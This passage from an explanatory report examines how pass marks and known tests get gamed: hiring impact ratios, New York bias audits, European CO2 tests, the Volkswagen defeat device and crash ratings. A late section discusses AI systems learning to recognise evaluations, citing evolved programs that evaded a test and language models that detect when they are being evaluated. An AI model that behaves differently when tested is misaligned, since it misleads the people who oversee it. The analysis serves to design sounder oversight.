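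Figures on how often the cars commit these errors would help settle the question. If incursions and missed school buses per mile rose while crashes per mile fell, that would suggest a trade-off. If both fell, the crash rate would look like a good guide to overall safety. To calculate those rates, a regulator would need counts of the events, the miles driven near work zones and the number of school buses the cars met, but the federal order does not require any of this data.

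## Setting a pass mark: the four-fifths rule in hiring

None of the American road-safety metrics came with an official pass mark, the value at which a system counts as compliant. Employers have had something close to one since 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies treat a hiring procedure as suspect if its selection rate for any racial, ethnic or sex group is less than 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Checking this takes only counts of applicants and hires in each group, so developers can easily build the rule into the training and testing of hiring software, and many have.

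### A rule of thumb that may lose its source

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. A ratio of 0.79 does not by itself break the law, and an employer with a ratio of 0.81 can still be sued.

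The law itself, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral excludes one group far more than another. Workers who sue must first show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the practice serves a business need. The workers can still win if they show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

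*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) points out that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, which it describes as a tool for regulators with limited resources. An employer can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose an employer hires 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 240 of 1,000 from group B. The ratio is exactly 0.8, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule, but if the procedure treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 400 times. An employer that hires 6 of 20 applicants from one group and 4 of 20 from the other has a ratio of 0.67 and fails the four-fifths rule, although one more hire from the second group would have put the ratio above 0.8.

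The result also depends on comparing hiring rates rather than rejection rates. If an employer hires 90 percent of one group and 75 percent of another, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, but the employer rejects people in the second group two and a half times as often.

The federal government is now withdrawing its support for the rule. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, partly because they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, and its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 (National Law Review). The proposal went to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate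 Impact Guidance*), but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

Rescinding the guidelines would not bind other agencies or change Title VII. The 0.8 threshold may therefore remain in contracts, software and local practice even if it loses its official source. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate-impact law is one of the few checks on automated systems that reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain.

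### New York's ratio without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, the audit information is public, and candidates have received notice, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP has enforced the law since July 2023.

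An independent auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, then divides it by the highest rate in that set to get the impact ratio. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not specify what an employer should do about a low one. Its drafters expected that publishing the results would lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to choose fairer ones.

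The impact ratio is attractive partly because it doesn't require knowing how well the applicants would have done the job. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls this a sensible reason for the city's choice, but adds that equal ratios do not show that a tool judges qualifications accurately.

### How the ratio enters training

Let SR be the share of a group's applicants that a hiring model selects. The four-fifths rule then becomes

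SR(lowest group) / SR(highest group) ≥ 0.8.

A developer can impose this as a constraint while training the model to predict, say, later job ratings. A common way is to add a penalty to the loss J(θ), so that the algorithm minimizes

J(θ) + λ × max(0, 0.8 × SR(highest) − SR(lowest)),

where λ sets how much a shortfall counts. Hiring decisions are all or nothing, which gives the algorithm no small steps to follow, so developers usually replace the selection rates with averages of the model's predicted probabilities. The ratio in training can therefore differ a little from the one an auditor would calculate.

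Suppose a model selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 200 of 1,000 from group B, a ratio of 0.67. It can pass by selecting 40 more people from group B. It can also pass by rejecting 50 more from group A, since 200 is 80 percent of 250, but this gets nobody else in group B a job. If the number of jobs is fixed at 500, the model can replace 23 people from group A with 23 from group B. All three changes satisfy the constraint, so a drafter who cares which one happens needs to look at the number of hires as well as the ratio.

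The penalty disappears at 0.8, so training does not push the ratio any higher. If raising the ratio reduces accuracy on the training data, it will end up almost exactly at 0.8. The same model would then fall below 0.8 on about half of all new sets of applicants. To pass 95 percent of the time despite this variation, a developer with 1,000 applicants per group and a selection rate of 30 percent in the favoured group has to aim for a true ratio of about 0.9. A company that can quietly repeat a failed audit needs much less margin.

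### Two ways to pass that defeat the purpose

A company can reach the ratio by picking the additional people carelessly. Suppose 75 percent of the people the model first selected from each group would do the job well. Of the 40 candidates in group B with the next-highest scores, 24 would do well, but of 40 chosen at random from the group B candidates the model rejected, only 10 would. Hiring either set raises the ratio to 0.8, but with the random set, only 67 percent of the hires from group B do well, compared with 75 percent from group A. A later model trained on these records will learn to rank group B lower, even though the difference came from how the company chose the additional people.

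Building the constraint into training protects against this better than adding people afterwards, because the loss still penalizes bad choices. But the model can distinguish good candidates from bad ones only as well as its data allow. If the company has hired few people from group B, its additional picks from that group may be close to random, even if no one intended that.

A model can also balance each group overall while it excludes a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues (2017) call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In the next example, half of each group are women:

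| | Men hired | Women hired | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 500 | 240 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Group B | 240 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 240 of 1,000 |
| Both groups | 300 of 1,000 | 240 of 1,000 | 540 of 2,000 |

The model passes both tests because group B's selection rate is 0.8 times group A's and women's is 0.8 times men's, but it hires no women from group B.

Local Law 144 would expose this case because it requires ratios for combinations of sex and race. But it does not cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Adding characteristics quickly produces too many subgroups to list. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, used alone or in combination, define 59,048 subgroups.

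Kearns and his colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case. The two problems are connected because, if a rule based only on protected characteristics can predict whom the model will hire, the people that rule singles out are being treated differently. In practice, ordinary machine learning methods often find such rules, so the researchers train a model against an automated auditor, which keeps searching for the subgroup with the worst violation while the model adjusts. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for reducing bias often satisfied the constraint for each characteristic separately but violated it substantially for combinations of characteristics.

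A regulator cannot solve the problem by requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 for every subgroup, because small groups can fail by chance. If a perfectly even-handed tool selects 30 percent of applicants and each of two groups has 50 applicants, the lower selection rate will be less than 80 percent of the higher one about 45 percent of the time. Kearns and his colleagues instead multiply each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. This keeps chance differences in tiny groups from dominating, but it also gives those groups less protection.

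### How 0.8 became a software setting

Since 1991, federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, so vendors cannot meet the four-fifths rule that way. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examines what vendors of hiring assessments disclosed about how they build their products and check them for bias. One method it describes is to test a trained model for adverse impact, remove the inputs that contribute most to the gap, and train it again. The developer can stop once the ratio reaches 0.8.

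Removing inputs until a model passes the four-fifths rule can improve the model. If a typing test lowers one group's selection rate for a job that involves little typing, removing the test makes the procedure fairer and no less accurate. But the same process might remove a useful input because doing so narrows the gap in selection rates, or keep an irrelevant one because the model already passes.

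Watkins and colleagues found that six of seven fairness toolkits, software packages for checking models, suggested an 80 percent threshold. In the documentation for one, the hiring company pymetrics wrongly called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another toolkit, Aequitas, applied the same threshold to other measures, such as how often a model wrongly flags people in each group. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one there and then used the 80 percent from a rival toolkit. By then the number was a default for decisions unrelated to hiring, although nobody had shown that it suited them.

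### When searching for a passing model is legitimate

Trying many models until one passes can serve the law's purpose, even though it resembles gaming. Suppose a developer trains twenty models that predict job performance equally well, and their impact ratios range from 0.65 to 0.88. Choosing the one with 0.88 gives more people a fair chance without any loss of accuracy for the employer. Workers in a disparate-impact case can win by showing that such an alternative existed. In lending, a bank that finds a less discriminatory model while defending its existing one must switch to the new model, according to Watkins and colleagues.

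In the example above, the constraint also gets 40 more people from group B hired. If the company chose them well, 24 of them succeed in jobs they would not have got under the original model. A company without a constraint might never have looked for the better model.

Searching becomes a problem when a model passes by luck, as can happen when a developer repeats a release test until one passes. A tool with a true ratio of 0.75 (selection rates of 30 and 22.5 percent) will reach 0.8 in about 35 percent of samples of 200 applicants per group. If the company can choose among three samples, at least one will pass about 73 percent of the time. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who rerun their analyses until a result looks significant. Retesting the chosen model on new applicants would show whether it is fairer or passed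 by luck.

Retesting does not settle the Justice Department's objection that employers will reach the number by taking race into account in individual decisions. A constraint on selection rates does push a model to use group membership. An employer can reach the same ratio by removing an irrelevant test or by adding people from one group until the ratio is 0.8, but removing the test is much easier to defend. A drafter who wants employers to remove irrelevant tests has to ask for the ratio and for evidence about the selection procedure, such as how well each input predicts performance.

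Other measures can supplement the impact ratio. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on invented profiles, calculates the ratio and records how often a decision changes when only the profile's name is changed. It also checks whether an agent requires more evidence from some groups than from others, which current bias audits do not examine. It treats a pass as "necessary rather than sufficient".

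### Who complied in New York

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Five months after the law took effect, the students had found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two companies can use the same software, but only the one that says it gives the score the most weight has to publish an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a company that has no such tool from one that has decided not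 to report it.

Of the 386 published ratios in the study, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below the four-fifths mark, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down. Selective publication is plausible because a published low ratio could help the EEOC or a private plaintiff, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

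Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published through early November 2024 and found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be partly reconciled with the earlier result, because an audit that covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and every combination can report 23 ratios. Even if few ratios are low, many audits can contain one. Still, many employers published unfavourable numbers, so withholding cannot have been universal. The larger uncertainty is what audits of the other Fortune 500 companies would have shown, since audits were available for only about 2 percent of them.

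Some audits gave little information about the tools. At least one used scores from a random-number generator, which will give every large group about the same result whatever the real tool does. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed", though the law has no pass mark, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor that recorded a failure.

Official enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, after the city had reviewed the same audits and found one. When the staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the responsible department. The department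 agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since gained staff, money and a more aggressive commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

New York's law provides poor evidence about whether publishing ratios makes hiring fairer, because so few employers published them. But employers and auditors already knew the number 0.8 and judged the published ratios by it, so leaving a pass mark out of a law does not stop people from applying one.

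### Results that bunch just inside a limit

Because a pass mark concentrates the whole reward at one point, researchers can look for its effect in the distribution of results. Without a pass mark, they would usually expect about as many results just above any given value as just below it. A gap just on the failing side and a spike just on the passing side suggest that people are responding to the pass mark.

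The four-hour target for English emergency departments, which some hospitals met partly by leaving patients in ambulances, produced such a spike, with many more patients than expected leaving the department in the minutes before the limit. The spike alone does not show whether staff treated patients faster or just moved them elsewhere. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye examined both possibilities by comparing actual waits with an estimate of what they would have been without the target. They estimated that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Doctors also admitted more of these patients to hospital, some probably to stop the clock. But deaths among the affected patients fell by 14 percent, and the researchers found suggestive evidence that the shorter waits were the reason.

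This strongly supports pass marks, because the same target that some hospitals gamed appears to have saved lives. A long wait in an emergency department is close to being the harm itself, so even staff who cared only about the limit often had to do something useful to meet it. Patients could benefit even though four hours had no special medical significance, but the limit did affect who received attention. Staff could still meet the target by hurrying a patient who had waited three hours and fifty minutes, but not one who had waited four hours and ten minutes.

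American fuel-economy rules show how little a company may have to improve to pass a threshold. The federal gas guzzler tax on inefficient cars rises in steps. A car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon is taxed $1,000, and one rated at 22.5 is not taxed. Over 12,000 miles, that improvement saves about 2.4 gallons, while going from 22.5 to 23.4 would save more than 20 gallons without changing the tax. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found that carmakers adjusted their cars' ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment. The improvements were often real but very small, so the ratings overstated how much carmakers had responded to the policy.

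The $1,000 damage limit for some federal crash reports creates the same incentive, since a repair estimate of $990 can exempt a company from reporting. Results from a learning algorithm should cluster even more tightly near a threshold than those from hospitals or carmakers, because the algorithm can adjust a model in tiny steps until the penalty reaches zero. For hiring tools, an official could start by looking for a spike just above 0.8 in the audit results that Gerchick and colleagues released as open data. A spike would not prove gaming, but the official could use it to choose which audits to repeat on new applicants.

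### A pass mark, a sliding scale or a range

A regulator can avoid the jump by using a sliding scale, where a fee, a subsidy or the frequency of inspections changes a little with each improvement. It can also require companies to report a range that shows how uncertain the figure is. The table compares both options with a pass mark of 0.8.

| | Gain from moving from 0.79 to 0.80 | Gain from moving from 0.80 to 0.90 | Main drawback |
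|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | The entire reward | None | Results bunch at the limit |
| Sliding scale | Small | About ten times as large | Pressure continues at high scores |
| Reported range | Depends on readers | Depends on readers | Readers may apply their own limit |

A sliding scale suits decisions that come in degrees. It gives companies far below the standard a reason to improve, whereas a pass mark may lead them to give up or look for an exemption. But a sliding scale needs a cap, because it rewards higher scores even after the metric has stopped tracking the goal. For the impact ratio, a natural cap is 1, though there is good reason to stop giving credit slightly below that, since selection rates can differ by chance.

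A regulator needs a pass mark for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an employer may use a tool at all, but it can apply the mark to the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval. If an employer hires 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 240 of 1,000 from another, the ratio of their hiring rates is 0.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.93, so the employer would not pass. An employer with 10,000 applicants per group and a ratio of 0.85 would pass, because its interval runs from 0.81 to 0.89. Employers can then improve their chances by collecting more data as well as by changing their models, and they gain less from picking a small, lucky sample.

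The range should also reflect missing information. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the audits they studied lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants per group had another 200 whose group it did not know. If all 200 belonged to group B, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.22, if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues used bounds of this kind to calculate that 70 percent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. They concede that applicants of unknown group are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

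Small employers are the main difficulty with this approach. A company with 50 applicants per group could almost never show that its ratio was above 0.8, however fair its tool. Local Law 144 lets employers that use the same tool pool their data into a larger sample. But they may set different cutoffs for the same scores, so a pooled ratio can hide an employer whose cutoff produces a low ratio. A regulator could require the vendor to pass on the pooled data and each small employer to disclose its cutoff, then use the data to test the tool at that cutoff.

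## Fixed tests and varied tests: vehicle emissions and crash ratings

An impact ratio depends on who happens to apply for a job, but car regulators can choose the conditions in which they test vehicles. They therefore also have to decide how much to tell manufacturers about those conditions in advance.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, now faces this decision for automated vehicles. According to Claims Journal, the agency plans to ask for comments on a list of "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them, and to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. But a developer who knows exactly what a test contains can train for it. If NHTSA published twenty scenes with exact speeds and positions, a developer could rebuild them in a simulator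 and run them millions of times. The car might then pass without being able to handle much beyond those twenty scenes.

### Why manufacturers want certainty

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and face penalties if the certification is wrong. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a 1972 decision available from Justia, a federal appeals court considered a crash test whose specifications allowed the dummy's neck to be very stiff or very flexible. A car could therefore pass with the manufacturer's dummy and fail with the government's. The court held that a test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than opinion.

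When the test is known in advance, competitors are also treated equally, and the standard is easier to enforce because a company cannot blame a failure on the examiner's personal judgment. Companies design cars years before they sell them, so they have less reason to invest in a safety feature if they cannot tell whether it will satisfy the regulator.

The agency does not have to announce every case it will test. A federal rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Explanation of usage*, covers standards that a vehicle must meet at "any" point in a range. If the range runs from 18 to 22 inches above the ground, the vehicle must pass at every height in that range, and the agency may choose which height to test. The manufacturer therefore knows the whole requirement but not which height the agency will choose.

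In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA judged that a fixed obstacle-course test would probably be inadequate on its own, and suggested a variable course as a basis for consumer ratings. It also noted that one-time tests of a finished vehicle can hardly verify how it will behave in unusual situations.

### What the UN and EU rules leave open

A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations have two versions under separate treaties. The version that applies to the United States only requires each country to consider it through its own rulemaking, and the law firm Sidley Austin expects the US will almost certainly not copy it into national law (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

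The other version is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to them on July 30 as draft Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it is not yet in force. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives January 2027 as the expected date.

The rules call for simulation, track tests and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Manufacturers must also monitor the vehicles after sale and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The performance requirements in the draft that Sidley described in March were qualitative. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision. Developers therefore have no official score to optimize,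 but they have to satisfy an assessor, and assessors' standards may differ.

Assessors check the manufacturer's results with tests of their own. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would allow these tests within the conditions the system was built for, at their edge or outside them. A competing proposal from SAE International, the engineering standards body, would have assessors tell the manufacturer which extra scenarios they want and request the evidence under agreed protocols (GlobalAutoRegs' *Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer's scenarios* (2026)). That would be fairer to the manufacturer, but assessors could not surprise it with the extra scenarios.

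The EU's regulation on automated driving is a useful compromise between fixed and varied tests. It lists a minimum set of scenarios, including a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h, a cyclist at 15 km/h, roadworks marked with cones, and a manhole lid that should not trigger emergency braking. The approval authority then chooses combinations of details such as the car's speed, the type and position of the obstacle, and the curve of the lane. It can also add scenarios, and it must record its choices so that others can repeat the test.

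The regulation requires the pass criteria to cover all safety-relevant combinations that may occur in the approved conditions, including untested ones. But some of the listed values are fixed, such as the pedestrian's speed of 5 km/h. A child can run into the road much faster than that, so an authority that varied only the car's speed would leave out a dangerous case.

### Europe's fuel figures, 2001 to 2023

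Europe's CO2 test for cars stayed the same while more money came to depend on the results. Until 2017, carmakers measured new models on the New European Driving Cycle, a gentle 20-minute run on laboratory rollers. Governments began to base car taxes on the results, and in 2009 the EU adopted limits on each carmaker's average emissions, with fines for exceeding them.

In its report series *From Laboratory to Road*, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. On the road, new cars emitted about 8 percent more CO2 than their official figures in 2001, about 25 percent more in 2011 and 42 percent more in 2015. The gap was still 39 percent in 2017.

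Over those years, the official average for new cars fell 30 percent, from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 119. Adding the gap to each figure gives about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of only 10 percent. Drivers thus got a little over a third of the improvement in the official figures.

Carmakers used details of the test procedure to lower their official figures. They could prepare the test car with favourable tyres, run the laboratory at the warm end of the permitted range and declare a value up to 4 percent below the one they had measured. Some of the gap between test and road results came from useful technology. Systems that switch off the engine at a standstill do save fuel, but the test overstated the saving because the car stood still for about a quarter of the time.

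The EU introduced a longer and faster laboratory test, the WLTP, for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. In a 2024 study of German drivers' records, the ICCT found a gap of about 8 percent for cars from 2018 and 14 percent for cars from 2022.

The 2018 figure may make the new test look better than it was. The EU planned to calculate later CO2 targets from carmakers' first WLTP results, so carmakers temporarily had a reason to want high results. In 2018 the European Commission found that carmakers were declaring values 4.5 percent higher on average than the measured ones, and that some had tested cars with a drained battery or the stop-start system switched off. Lawmakers responded by basing the targets on measured values. Carmakers had a reason to inflate results on the same test one year and understate them the next, because the law used the results differently.

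Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use. The Commission published the first results in 2024, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 24 percent more CO2 than their official values and diesels 18 percent more. The ICCT used a different sample, so these higher figures do not show that the gap suddenly widened.

| New cars from | Official test | CO2 on the road compared with the official value |
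|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old laboratory test | 8% higher |
| 2011 | Old laboratory test | 25% higher |
| 2015 | Old laboratory test | 42% higher |
| 2017 | Old laboratory test | 39% higher |
| 2018, Germany | WLTP | 8% higher |
| 2022, Germany | WLTP | 14% higher |
| 2021, petrol, on-board meters | WLTP | 24% higher |
| 2021, diesel, on-board meters | WLTP | 18% higher |
| 2021, plug-in hybrids, on-board meters | WLTP | 3.5 times as high |

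Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, did far worse. For cars from 2023, the campaign group Transport & Environment calculated emissions of nearly five times the official value. The main fault is in the formula that estimates the share of distance driven on electricity. It assumed about 84 percent, while the meters showed about 27 percent. Carmakers could improve the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, even if the owner never charged it. The EU has lowered the assumed share for new models since 2025, which makes the official figures more accurate but does not change how people drive.

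A meter lets officials measure the gap between laboratory and road results each year, across millions of trips that no carmaker selected, but it does not narrow the gap on its own either. The EU's 2019 law on car emissions required the Commission to study whether it could use such data to correct carmakers' averages from 2030. That would give carmakers a reason to cut emissions on the road rather than in the laboratory, although officials would then have to guard against meters that under-report.

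### Volkswagen and the move to the road

Volkswagen went further than fitting favourable tyres. Its diesel cars contained software that recognized an official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. During a test, the cars kept their emission controls fully on. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which accused the company in September 2015, said that in ordinary driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

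Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. In their 2014 report for the ICCT, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so ordinary driving could not explain the Volkswagens' results. Changing the speed pattern on the rollers might not have exposed the software, because it could still have recognized a test from the straight steering wheel.

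Other carmakers relied on the published test conditions instead of detecting the test itself. European laboratories had to be between 20 and 30 °C, and many diesels reduced their exhaust treatment in colder weather. Manufacturers said this protected the engine. Volkswagen software fully applied one such control only between 15 and 33 °C, although much of Europe is below 15 °C for much of the year. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this software was a prohibited defeat device.

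The EPA responded to the scandal by telling carmakers that it would add tests under conditions that could be expected in normal use. One of its officials said publicly that the companies did not need to know what those tests would be.

The EU made an on-road test part of approval for new models in September 2017. The car carries portable instruments and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic, so no two trips are the same. The rules first allowed NOx emissions up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car, and later up to 1.43 times.

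Varying the trip greatly narrowed the gap for the pollutant and conditions that the rule covered. Before the change, the ICCT had tested fifteen modern diesels on the road and found average emissions of about seven times the limit. In 2019, Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues at the EU's Joint Research Centre reported, in *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions of the real-driving emissions test*, that the newer diesels they tested met the 168-milligram limit in on-road tests. But carbon monoxide emissions, which the on-road test did not limit, rose up to 7.5-fold when the researchers drove more aggressively than the official procedure allows.

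### Could software learn to recognize a test?

Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating. The security researcher Bruce Schneier argues in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that a learning system might arrive at the same solution without anyone intending it. If engineers asked it to maximize an engine's performance while passing the emissions test, it could learn to control emissions only during tests, without understanding that this was cheating. The engineers would see good performance and a pass, and might be unable to work out why from the system's parameters.

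The argument depends on how the developer writes the objective. In the simplest case, the reward counts performance on every trip and emissions only during the test, and the system can tell from its inputs when it is being tested. A system trained this way gains from recognizing the test. Similarly, a driving system gains from recognizing official scenes if it is penalized much more for failing them than for making the same mistake elsewhere. If the developer penalizes emissions equally on every simulated trip, recognizing the emissions test brings no advantage.

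Nobody has publicly shown a road vehicle that learned to detect an official test in this way. The closest demonstration comes from simulated evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, describes how the biologist Charles Ofria tried to keep small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because programs had evolved that did not copy themselves when given the test environment's inputs.

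Ofria then made the inputs in the test match those outside it. The programs evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed. Removing the signs of a test therefore helps, but a system that misbehaves only occasionally can still pass a single trial.

Language models can also tell tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of both. Given one of each, the best model would rate the actual test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. This does not show that training had taught the model to exploit the ability. Together with Ofria's result, though, the finding makes Schneier's scenario plausible enough to plan for. The precaution is to compare behaviour in the test with behaviour outside it, which is how Volkswagen was caught.

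### Crash ratings

Fixed tests have also saved lives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published crash ratings since 1995, using set speeds, barriers and dummies. It found that drivers of cars rated good in its original side test were 70 percent less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor, after allowing for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. In its older frontal test, 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier. Drivers of cars rated good in that test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

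Cautious people may choose well-rated cars, which could explain part of those cars' better safety record. But a crash test measures the forces on a body in a real collision, and a stronger structure protects people in many similar collisions. Ratings can also spread technology before a law requires it. NHTSA credits its rollover ratings with encouraging electronic stability control, which 29 percent of model year 2006 cars had before any standard required it.

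IIHS exposed the weakness in 2012, when it began to crash cars at 40 mph with only a quarter of the front overlapping the barrier on the driver's side. Only three of the first eleven luxury and near-luxury models tested earned a good or acceptable rating, although such cars did well in the older test. Carmakers then strengthened their designs, and by 2016 nearly three-quarters of the 97 vehicles they had changed earned a good rating.

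In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. In the passenger-side test of a Toyota RAV4, the structure collapsed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. Some models had visible reinforcement on the driver's side that the passenger's side lacked. Others looked symmetrical but performed differently on the two sides.

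IIHS later found that drivers of cars rated good in the driver's-side test were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. But the test had given carmakers no reason to protect the passenger equally. Many of them fixed this once IIHS began to rate the passenger side too. In the first group of midsize cars with passenger-side ratings, published in 2017, ten of thirteen were rated good.

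IIHS could have chosen at random which side of the car to test from the start. A carmaker would then have had to strengthen both sides or accept an even chance of failing, and IIHS would still have wrecked only one car per model. To let buyers compare models on the same test, IIHS could have made one random choice for all of a year's cars after their designs were final.

### When announcing the test works better

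Announcing what will be tested sometimes works better than keeping it secret. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear considers police who can watch only part of a road. If they announce which part, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If they keep it secret, drivers slow down everywhere when the expected fine is large enough, and otherwise speed everywhere.

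The same reasoning applies to a driving test. Suppose there are 100 relevant situations, the agency can test 10 and it costs a company $2 million to make its car safe in each. If the company does not know which ones the agency will test, it will pay for a situation only if

chance of a test × loss from failing it > cost of fixing it.

With a 10 percent chance, the loss from each failure has to exceed $20 million.

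| Loss from each failed situation | Situations fixed if the agency announces the 10 | Situations fixed if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10 | 100 |
| $15 million | 10 | 0 |

An agency with weak penalties therefore does better to announce a few important test situations, while one that can keep a car off the road does better not to reveal which situations it will test. Lazear draws a similar conclusion for schools. Pupils who find learning very hard may study only if they know what the exam will cover, but a broad, unpredictable exam encourages more learning among those who learn easily.

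The case for the open selection is probably stronger for learned systems than the table suggests. The table counts the cost of each situation separately, but training a car to yield to pedestrians in 50 varied scenes will usually help it in the next 50. Covering the whole range then costs well under 100 times as much as covering one situation. This does not hold if the situations have little in common, such as encountering a school bus and a flooded road.

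In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study an employee who has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, while his employer wants effort on both. If the employer publishes how much each task counts, the employee favours the one that gives him the better return. If he is unsure which task will count more, he spreads his effort to avoid a bad outcome, but the employer has to compensate him for the added risk. This opacity works best when the employer needs both tasks done together, and when the employee has only a weak preference between them and strongly dislikes risk.

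A company may dislike risk, but a standard learning algorithm maximizes the average reward. If a random draw decides each time whether braking or steering counts, training works as if each always counted half. Uncertain weights will therefore not make the system hedge, although they may change what its developers choose to work on. Drawing test cases at random from the whole range affects the algorithm more, because its average score then measures performance across that range, and mastering twenty scenes cannot raise it much.

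### Secrecy, chance and hindsight

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes several ways to make a metric harder to game. The evaluator can keep it secret, choose it after the work is done, or randomize part of it.

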